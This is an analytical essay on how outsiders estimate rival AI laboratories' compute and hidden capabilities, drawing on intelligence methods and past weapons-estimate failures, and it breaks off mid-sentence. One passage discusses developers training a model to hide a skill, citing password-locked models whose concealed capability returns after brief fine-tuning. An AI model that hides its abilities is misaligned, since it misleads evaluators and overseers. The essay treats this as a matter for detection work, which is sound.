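Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and estimates of their 2025 output differed by a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips that year. In September the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it would make about 800,000.

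Stockpiled parts probably explain much of the difference. Each Ascend 910C, the leading model at the time, combines two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei despite the export controls, enough for a million 910Cs before losses in assembly. Kessler may have been counting what Chinese factories could produce, while SemiAnalysis counted what Huawei could assemble. That autumn the firm TechInsights took some 910Cs apart and found TSMC dies and South Korean memory inside. This supports the higher count for 2025, but it is also a reason to doubt that Huawei could keep up the pace once its stock ran out.

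For 2026, the high estimate came from US officials. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend range, enough for 800,000 chips with two dies each. In December it reported that White House officials expected Huawei to be able to make a few million 910Cs that year. The administration was then allowing Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 chip to China, and a high estimate of Huawei's output made that decision easier to defend. Kessler's low figure suited an official who was defending the export controls. These interests don't prove either estimate wrong, but an analyst should look for a count from someone with less at stake.

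Huawei doesn't publish its output, so there is no official figure to settle the dispute. The differences matter less for total computing power than they seem to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

Chip counts also overstate what a laboratory can train. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, estimates that training a model with two trillion parameters would take 30,000 H100s or 60,000 910Cs. At that ratio, Huawei's 200,000 to 800,000 chips in 2025 were equivalent to 100,000 to 400,000 H100s. The estimate omits the length of the run, though, and 30,000 chips do as much work in one month as 15,000 do in two.

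*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chips have done better at running finished models than at training new ones. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Ascend chips. In June 2026, a Huawei-led team used 1,000 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). Post-training comes after pretraining and usually needs fewer chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he expected Huawei's training chips no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. An analyst who counted every Ascend chip as training capacity before then would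 probably have overestimated DeepSeek.

### How much compute DeepSeek had in early 2025

DeepSeek's V3 paper put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, based on renting 2,048 chips at $2 an hour each. When stock markets fell over its R1 model in January 2025, many readers took this figure as a measure of the whole company's resources. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several types: about 10,000 H100s, about 10,000 H800s, and the rest mainly H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules.

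An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, while an H20 has about 15% of the H100's calculating speed. At that rate, 30,000 H20s count as 4,500 H100s, so the whole stock comes to 10,000 + 10,000 + 4,500 = 24,500 H100 equivalents, about half of Wang's figure.

DeepSeek's numbers and SemiAnalysis's can both be right, because a company does not use all its chips for one training run. The V3 paper excluded the cost of earlier research and failed experiments. In theory, 24,500 H100 equivalents could have trained V3 in five days. DeepSeek later disclosed some of its other chip use. It reported that on one day in late February 2025 it used up to about 2,200 H800s to answer users' requests. When its R1 paper appeared in *Nature* that September, the company said it had used 512 H800s for R1's additional training, and acknowledged for the first time that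 it also owned older A100 chips.

Whether DeepSeek had H100s, and if so how it got them, is still disputed. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had large volumes of H100s despite the export ban. Nvidia replied that, as far as it could tell, DeepSeek had used legally purchased H800s. For a nowcast, the more important mistake was treating the chips used in one published training run as a measure of what the company could do next.

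### What images, power and tenders add

A large training run needs a large building with a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the power capacity of big American data centres from building permits and by counting cooling units in satellite images. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 67,000 of them.

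The same site would hold much less compute if the chips were Huawei's. SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system used about 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's newest system for the same performance. An analyst who sees the building but guesses the wrong supplier can therefore misjudge its compute by more than a factor of two. Images also can't show which customer is using the chips, or whether the laboratory rents more abroad.

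A power contract shows the most electricity a site can draw, and the site's heat shows whether that electricity is being used. In 2025 an environmental group flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and found 33 gas turbines running, although the company had applied for permits for only 15.

Tenders and approvals give the earliest warning, but they record only plans. In 2025, Bloomberg found from such documents that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in the western deserts. American officials it consulted thought that all of China had about 25,000. In April 2026, DeepSeek advertised for staff to run a data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to DoNews. The company had not recruited for this kind of work before, which suggests that it meant to own more of its compute. None of these records shows how much of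 the capacity would go to training.

### Why better algorithms weaken the link

An analyst can estimate a rival model's capability by plotting past models' scores against their training compute and reading off the score at the rival's estimated compute. Developers of the newest closed models no longer publish their compute, so the plot has the fewest points where the analyst most needs them. The relation between compute and score also changes as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. If the halving time is eight months, a year of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.8. At 22 months the factor is 1.5, and at two months it is 64.

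So a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, the middle estimate for the invented laboratory, would match a run from a year earlier that used anywhere from 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations. The top of that range is more than forty times the bottom, compared with nine times for the range produced by the guesses about the chips and the run. Compute is still worth estimating, since the same study found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

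Ranking models from different laboratories by training compute can put them in the wrong order. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, about twelve times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. But Llama scores 127.7 on Epoch AI's capability index, while the March 2025 version of V3, released eight months after Llama 3.1, scores 136.5.

Methods also spread quickly between laboratories. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that several laboratories followed OpenAI's o1 with reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible may be enough to make rivals put more effort into it. A rival can reduce its compute further by training on a stronger model's outputs. An estimate based on compute is therefore likely to understate a follower's capabilities. It is more reliable for ruling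 out a very large pretraining run that the rival lacks the chips for.

### Judging American laboratories from outside

An analyst in Beijing has the harder version of this problem, because the leading American models are closed and some are secret, but American companies publish more about their business. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, tracks the leading companies' revenue, which pays for chips. That revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Kwa, a researcher at METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate from Anthropic's figures on code output how much faster its researchers had become. This is difficult because writing code is only part of their work. If the rest took half their time and could not go any faster, even instant coding would only double their output. Colleagues at METR disagree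 with Kwa's assumptions.

An outsider who looks only at released models can be badly misled. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year until Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the published scores to argue that the company had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. But Claude Opus 4.7, the model that ordinary customers could buy that April, was only one point above the trend. If Anthropic had not disclosed Mythos Preview, an outsider testing Opus 4.7 would have concluded that the company's progress was normal.

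In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of progress that covers an unreleased model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but considered shared safety standards more urgent. The measure, log-perplexity, is a model's average error in predicting unseen text after pretraining alone, so lower is better. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

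In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend for METR to OpenAI's record, leaving out the unreleased model. The score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The same difference in score therefore represents less time now, so a rival 0.04 behind would have needed 22 months to catch up at the old rate but needs about three at the new one.

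A Chinese laboratory can't place its own models on this scale, because the test text comes from OpenAI's private code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the test set is small and that developers split text into tokens differently, which changes the scores. The record also leaves out post-training. It barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while reasoning models greatly expanded what users could do. An outsider relying on it in 2025 would have thought OpenAI was making almost no progress.

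METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Its main calculation gave 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so an analyst counting Anthropic's chips would have missed the change. Public releases would also have hidden much of it. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone looking only at released models could still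 argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump at Mythos, which the internal models rule out.

If progress has doubled in speed, a model that Anthropic holds for four months hides as much progress as eight months used to bring.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. An outsider could have used the algorithmic estimates to infer capability from Anthropic's compute, and the forecasts to test a nowcast of its next model.

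The public wording also differed from the company's private view. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two in the private version, which METR read, and considered it plausible that the overall speed-up was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An analyst in Beijing who relied on the August report would have learned this only in November.

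## What intelligence analysts add

All the estimates so far start from something a rival publishes, sells or builds in the open. Intelligence agencies also have to estimate what a rival deliberately hides, sometimes from a handful of observations. Several of their techniques work without secret sources, so a company or university could use them too.

### Counting tanks from serial numbers

In early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London began to study the markings on captured German equipment. Earlier estimates of German war production had come from pre-war data, secret sources and interrogations. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, recall that an analyst could find a report to support almost any output figure for any factory. Analysts chose the figures that seemed reasonable, so their estimates mostly reflected what they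 already believed.

The markings included serial numbers. Suppose that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the Allies capture *k* of them at random. The largest number they see, *m*, is probably somewhat below the total. A good guess is that the run of unseen numbers above *m* is as long as the average run below it. The *m* − *k* unseen numbers below *m* fall into *k* runs, so the average run is *m*/*k* − 1:

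estimated total = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

For captured tanks numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60, the estimated total is 60 + 60/4 − 1 = 74. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the same formula from the average largest number in a sample. For a total of *N* and a sample of *k*, that average is *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1), which is exactly 60 when *N* is 74 and *k* is 4.

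Four tanks still leave a wide range of possible totals. If the Germans had built 126, the chance of drawing four numbers no higher than 60 would be about 5%. The formula also requires knowing where the numbering starts. When that is unknown, Clark and colleagues use the spread *s* between the smallest and largest numbers to estimate the total as *s* × (1 + 2/(*k* − 1)) − 1. The spread here is 41, which gives about 67.

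After the war, the Allies could check their estimates against the records of the German armaments ministry. The figures are tanks per month.

| Month | German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for June 1940 and within 10% for the other two months, while the conventional estimates were between 4.5 and 8 times the true figure. The comparison slightly favors the serial-number method, because the conventional figures date from August 1942 and the embassy group, which only started work the following year, made its estimates in hindsight. By the end of the war the method was much faster. By January 1945 the group knew how many Panther tanks Germany had built in November 1944, and its reports on V-2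 rockets came out about two weeks after the period they covered.

Real serial numbers were messier than the formula assumes. German tank makers numbered chassis in blocks of 100 and left the end of a block empty when they changed the design, so the analysts had to work out how full the blocks usually were. Gearbox numbers had no such gaps. Just before D-Day, the analysts estimated Panther output from the wheels of two captured tanks. Each rubber tyre carried the number of the mould that made it. One maker's numbers went up to 77 with an average gap of about 3, which implied about 80 moulds. British manufacturers knew how many tyres a mould could produce, and the analysts arrived at an estimate of 270 Panthers for February 1944, when the true figure was 276.

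The method failed when the group counted the wrong thing. It estimated from component numbers that Germany had built 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944. The Germans had probably built no more than 6,000, because they had run short of sheet metal for final assembly. The group also underestimated assault gun production by 71% for 1942 and 62% for 1943, largely because field teams preferred to collect markings from tanks.

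AI models have no serial numbers, but chips usually carry production codes, and an analyst who obtained enough Huawei chips could try something similar. The V-1 error would be easy to repeat, because the estimate that Huawei had enough dies for a million Ascend 910Cs is a count of components, and the company would finish far fewer if it ran short of memory chips. Chips that reach foreign laboratories are also unlikely to be a random sample.

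### Warning indicators

Warning analysts list the steps a rival must take to reach a goal and then watch for them. They write the list in advance, because almost any odd event can look like a sign in hindsight. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that physicists in the two countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

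Someone watching for a secret AI project could look for the same sign. When Ozyrus (2019), in *What would be the signs of AI manhattan projects starting*, put the question to the forum LessWrong, one reply suggested that prominent experts would suddenly drop out of public view. Another pointed out that a government could hide the project inside a public one that needs the same people, such as a moon base. A draft list might look like this:

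| Step the project must take | What outsiders might see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble a team | Several leading researchers stop publishing and attending conferences within a few months | They joined a company that publishes little |
| Protect the team | Travel bans or security vetting for AI staff | General fear of espionage |
| Obtain chips | Large orders through buyers with no known AI business | Resale to ordinary companies |
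| Build and power a site | A new substation and cooling equipment on state or military land | A normal government data centre |
| Train the model | Heat and near-constant power use for months, but no announcement | A failed commercial run, or a site that serves users |
| Use the model | Attacks that exploit many unknown software flaws at once | Skilled human hackers, or someone else's model |

The value of a sign depends on how much more likely it is if a secret project exists than if none does. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. If the chance of such advice is 90% with a secret project and 60% without one, it raises a 10% probability of a project to only 14%. A sign with a 40% chance if there is a project and a 2% chance if there isn't would raise it to 69%. An analyst can't just multiply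 the effects of several signs, because one innocent cause, such as a new state-owned AI company, could produce the first four rows of the table at once.

The list is better for detecting a new government project than a secret model inside an existing laboratory. Anthropic already had the staff, chips and data centres it needed for Claude Mythos Preview, so hardly any of these indicators would have changed.

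Watching many indicators takes a lot of labour, and AI may help. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found no system that could reliably predict international crises, but judged tracking indicators to be one of the two most promising uses of AI. *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* (Kruus, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) expects models to combine satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents into a single searchable system. Ambiguous signs would still be hard to interpret.

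### Comparing rival explanations

Evidence for an analyst's favourite explanation often fits the other explanations just as well. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to deal with this. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, including deception, and asks what evidence would not be expected if each were true. Evidence expected under all of them doesn't help the analyst choose, and the analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

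A Chinese open-weight model may score badly on hacking tasks, as Kimi K3 did, for several reasons. The developer may lack the skill to do better, or may have left attack data out of training, as Alibaba says it did with Qwen4-Max. The developer may also have trained the public version to hide what it can do, or the testers may have set the model up badly. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

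| Test | Developer lacks the skill | Developer left out attack data | Developer hid the skill | Testers made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Ordinary programming | Probably low | Normal | Normal | Low |
| Hacking tasks on the developer's own servers | Still low | Still low | Still low | Higher |
| Hacking tasks after a little extra training | Slightly higher | Gradual rise | Sudden jump | Still low |

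The low hacking score is the same in every column, so it can't help the analyst choose among the explanations. A normal programming score would count against the first and last, and the extra training could then separate the other two. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the user gave a password, and found that training on a few good examples often brought it back. An analyst needs the model's weights to run this test freely, so it works much better on Chinese open-weight models than on closed American ones.

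Analysts can't easily rule out deception, but they can estimate how difficult and damaging it would be for the rival. After 1940, German tank makers replaced their names with three-letter codes for security, but Krupp's factory in Magdeburg only filed its name off the old nameplate and stamped the code on it. Other factories kept the same army inspectors, whose numbered stamps identified the factories. A laboratory that wanted to look weak would likewise have to make its papers, staff and products all fit that impression, and would lose customers to stronger competitors. When a commercial laboratory looks weak, a late release is usually a more plausible explanation than deliberate disguise.

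### When nothing turns up

An analyst who has watched for a secret project and seen nothing has learned something. Suppose the analyst starts with a 10% probability that the project exists, and thinks there is a 70% chance of seeing a sign if it does and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. There are then two ways to see nothing:

- the project exists and stays hidden: 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030
- there is no project and no false alarm: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

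The probability that the project exists is now 0.030 ÷ (0.030 + 0.855), or about 3.4%. If the chance of seeing a sign is only 20%, the 0.030 becomes 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.080, and the probability is about 8.6%.

| Chance of a sign if the project exists | Probability after no sign | Probability after a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |

Finding no evidence is therefore reassuring only if the search would probably have found some. The chance of detection is also the hardest number to estimate. Past secret projects are a biased guide because the ones nobody discovered are missing from the record. A second, independent search with the same 70% chance would bring the probability down to 1.1%. But if good security defeats both searches in the same way, the second adds almost nothing.

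If seeing a sign would raise the probability that a rival has a capability, not seeing it has to lower that probability. Analysts break this rule when they treat missing evidence as proof of good concealment, as American agencies did with Iraq's supposed weapons before the 2003 war.

For a leading laboratory, an analyst might start at a very different probability, such as 95%, because the laboratory almost certainly has some unreleased model. If such a model has a 20% chance of producing a sign, seeing none lowers the probability only to 94%. The useful question is how good the model is, and the lack of signs provides little evidence of that.

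### Putting numbers on "probably"

Analysts also have to tell other people how sure they are. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility", though none came. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who helped to run the CIA board that oversaw these estimates, recalls a senior State Department official asking him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

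Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave each of five phrases a range of odds. They had begun with eleven phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", thought that numbers gave language a false precision, and he gave up on making the chart official. A survey at the CIA supported Kent's worry. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

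American intelligence agencies now have an official scale for expressing probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets seven ranges, which the table compares with Kent's.

| Official term | Official range | Kent's nearest term | Kent's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None | |
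| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, and tells analysts not to put both in one sentence. An analyst could write that DeepSeek is likely to have a better unreleased model, then add in a separate sentence that confidence is moderate because the judgement rests on past releases. A research note from the National Intelligence University gives the example of a low-confidence judgement that an invasion is "almost certainly" coming, which makes no sense because nobody should be 95% sure of something on poor evidence.

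Analysts may not use the official seven-range probability scale much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who worked on thousands of assessments says only a tiny percentage used it, and proposes four ranges instead. But there is evidence against using fewer ranges. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded almost 900,000 forecasts of world events to coarser scales, including the official one. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

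Readers also need to see the numbers behind probability terms. Wintle and colleagues tested the official terms on 924 people in 2019. Readers' interpretations were much closer to the intended meanings when the numerical range followed each term in brackets, but a link to the table of ranges made little difference.

### Tests of the techniques

Agencies widely teach analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), but experiments have mostly failed to show that it improves judgement. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with others from the same group who had not. The untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. A related study of fifty analysts found that those using ACH skipped some of its steps, and that the method might increase errors. An earlier experiment by Lehner and colleagues found that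 ACH reduced the tendency to favour one's first idea, but only among people with no experience of intelligence work.

These are small studies of artificial problems with known answers, and real analysts may benefit from writing down explanations they would otherwise forget. But there is little reason to trust an estimate more just because an analyst filled in a table to get it.

Simple arithmetic helped far more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the analysts' answers, which together cut the average error by 61%.

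The evidence for training in forecasting is stronger. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Working in teams also improved accuracy, and the best volunteers, called superforecasters, continued to outperform the others from year to year.

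Forecasting skill, however, has not been enough on AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. Across the questions the institute could score by then, it found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. Tournament forecasts can also be checked within a few years, whereas estimates of a secret model's capabilities may never be.

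### What secret sources can and cannot supply

Intercepted messages, stolen files and human informants can reveal facts that no statistical method can recover, such as the date a model first worked, its internal test scores, or how a company divides its chips between research and customers. The estimated gap between all models depends on a guess about release delay, which a single internal email could replace. For the same reason, a foreign intelligence service would want the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

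A secret report can be wrong. The embassy group in London had plenty of them, and some were probably accurate, but nobody could tell which. A source inside an AI laboratory may repeat a rumour or have seen only a demonstration of a model's best results. The few people cleared to read the report may not know enough about machine learning to notice.

Even a perfect spy can't learn what a rival hasn't yet decided. Kent made this point about an airfield that a foreign government might or might not extend. In AI, an informant could report that a model exists, but if the company's managers are still arguing about whether to release it, the informant can't know what they will decide.

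Open sources can also be enough on their own. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* describes how DeepSeek's R1 shook political and financial circles in January 2025. But a month earlier, the company had published a detailed report on V3, the model R1 was built on.

### Proposals for better intelligence on foreign AI

The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of March 2026 called China "the most capable competitor" in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That phrase gives China's rank but not the size of the gap between China and the United States.

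The most detailed proposals come from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in a 2026 report on the automation of AI research. The institute proposes that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI set up a joint organisation for Chinese technology, with one leadership and shared computer systems. The organisation's targets would include laboratory executives, research leaders, chip companies and regulators. Regulators are a sensible choice because Chinese companies' filings to register their AI services might contain the early dates that outsiders lack. Analysts of Chinese technology across the agencies would see all the raw intercepts and informants' reports on these targets. This would help them compare explanations, but it would also increase the damage one leak could do.

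The institute also wants agencies to hire outside AI specialists and to warn senior officials when Chinese AI poses an imminent risk. It separately recommends that they track foreign computing power much as they track nuclear material today, using satellite and infrared images, intercepts, informants and records of chip sales to find large data centres. The institute says this would be needed to check any agreement to limit AI development, because inspectors can't monitor undeclared data centres.

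A draft US House spending bill would require the State Department to report on China's progress towards AI that can do research and improve itself without human help, according to the South China Morning Post. The report would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law and would compare Chinese and American systems using independent public benchmarks. Those benchmarks are easy to check, but they cover only released models.

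Any of these plans would need analysts who can speak freely. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching American intelligence staff to keep quiet. Cooperation between the agencies is also poor. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported in November that the CIA was reluctant to lend staff to the National Intelligence Council, the body that produces NIEs. The joint organisation would also depend on agencies lending it staff.

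## How accurate past estimates of hidden weapons programmes were

Past estimates of hidden weapons programmes can be tested against what inspectors, defectors or opened archives later revealed. Governments have hidden these programmes as carefully as any company hides its best model. Most of the available estimates are American, because the United States has declassified far more of them than other countries have.

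### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, American analysts had repeated their view that the most probable date was mid-1953. The table is based on *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), a study by a CIA historian.

| Date of estimate | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
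| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The October 1946 estimate was a single paragraph based on almost no evidence, but it was the least wrong of the estimates. As analysts studied the question further, they moved the likely date to the late end of the range.

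Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers from the American wartime bomb project, and they had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. But open Soviet discussion of atomic research had stopped when the Second World War broke out, so they had to judge Soviet physics by what it had been before the war. By March 1948, CIA officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The literature remained a problem even after Soviet scientists began to publish again. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, a 1958 CIA study of Soviet nuclear power relied partly on open technical papers, most of which went out of date within a year or two.

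Without papers, the analysts turned to uranium supplies. The United States controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, while some Soviet ore contained as little as 1–2%. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little even of this low-grade ore. The United States and Britain bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment, and the analysts assumed these measures were working.

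The analysts then used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one American physicists had started in December 1942. The first American bomb test came 31 months after that reactor started. The analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit".

The Soviets moved at almost exactly the American pace. Their first reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the bomb test followed 32 months later. The analysts had the starting date about five months too late, which accounts for the whole error in their lower limit. Their much larger error, of more than three years, came from assuming that a uranium shortage would slow the Soviets down. Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide because the Soviets had help that the Americans lacked, including spies, German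 scientists, a published American report and the knowledge that a bomb would work. These advantages probably made up for poorer ore and a war-damaged economy.

The CIA had evidence against the uranium figures. In January 1947, an informant in a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except to extract uranium metal from ore. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed three railway wagons of it going to a known uranium plant near Moscow, and wartime aerial photographs confirmed that the Bitterfeld plant could produce that much.

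Analysts calculated that this calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They believed that the Soviets had a total of about 2,700 tons of uranium, which would have lasted less than four years at that rate. One of the two figures had to be wrong, and the analysts kept the geological estimate of the uranium supply. They concluded that the Soviets were planning large reactors without enough uranium to supply them. In fact, the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

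In July 1948 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. Its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, also raised the number of bombs the Soviets might have by 1955 to a maximum of 20 or 50, depending on when they finished the first. But the CIA kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for that first bomb, even though scarce uranium had been a main reason for choosing such a late date.

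The analysts were also watching for the wrong type of reactor. A reactor that makes plutonium from ordinary uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. The Soviets had chosen graphite because it was quicker. The CIA did not know this, but it knew they could produce heavy water on a large scale.

On 3 September 1949, filters on an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. This set off the 112th alert of a new detection system, and the previous 111 had all been due to natural causes. Burr (2009) notes that on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the explosion, CIA analysts repeated their estimate that the first Soviet bomb would probably come in mid-1953.

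The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress in October that the estimate had been off by only "a few months", counting from the earliest possible date, mid-1950. The committee's chairman read out the most probable date, which was off by almost four years. An analyst who gives two dates should therefore say in advance which one to judge the estimate by.

Historians disagree about why American estimates of the Soviet bomb programme were wrong. Vince Houghton blames the break-up of the centralised wartime intelligence effort, but the reviewers of his book in *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues) find this unconvincing. One argues that the Americans had no access to Soviet laboratories, whereas they had been able to inspect German ones after invading. Others blame the exclusion of outside scientists and a belief that the Soviet Union was too backward to build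 a bomb quickly. Lack of access explains why the evidence was thin, but it doesn't explain why the estimates left out the calcium, which the CIA knew about for more than two years. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained a month after the test that the estimates had rested entirely on prewar geology.

### The bomber gap

In the 1950s, the US Air Force overestimated the Soviet bomber force. On 13 July 1955, American air attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet heavy bomber, in three formations. According to a chapter by Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the period, Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice as many Bisons as they had flown. The analysts estimated from the factory's floor space how many it could build with two shifts, and assumed that a second factory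 would follow. They also believed that the Soviet Union needed about 500 bombers to attack the important targets in the United States, so they were inclined to accept evidence that it was building that many.

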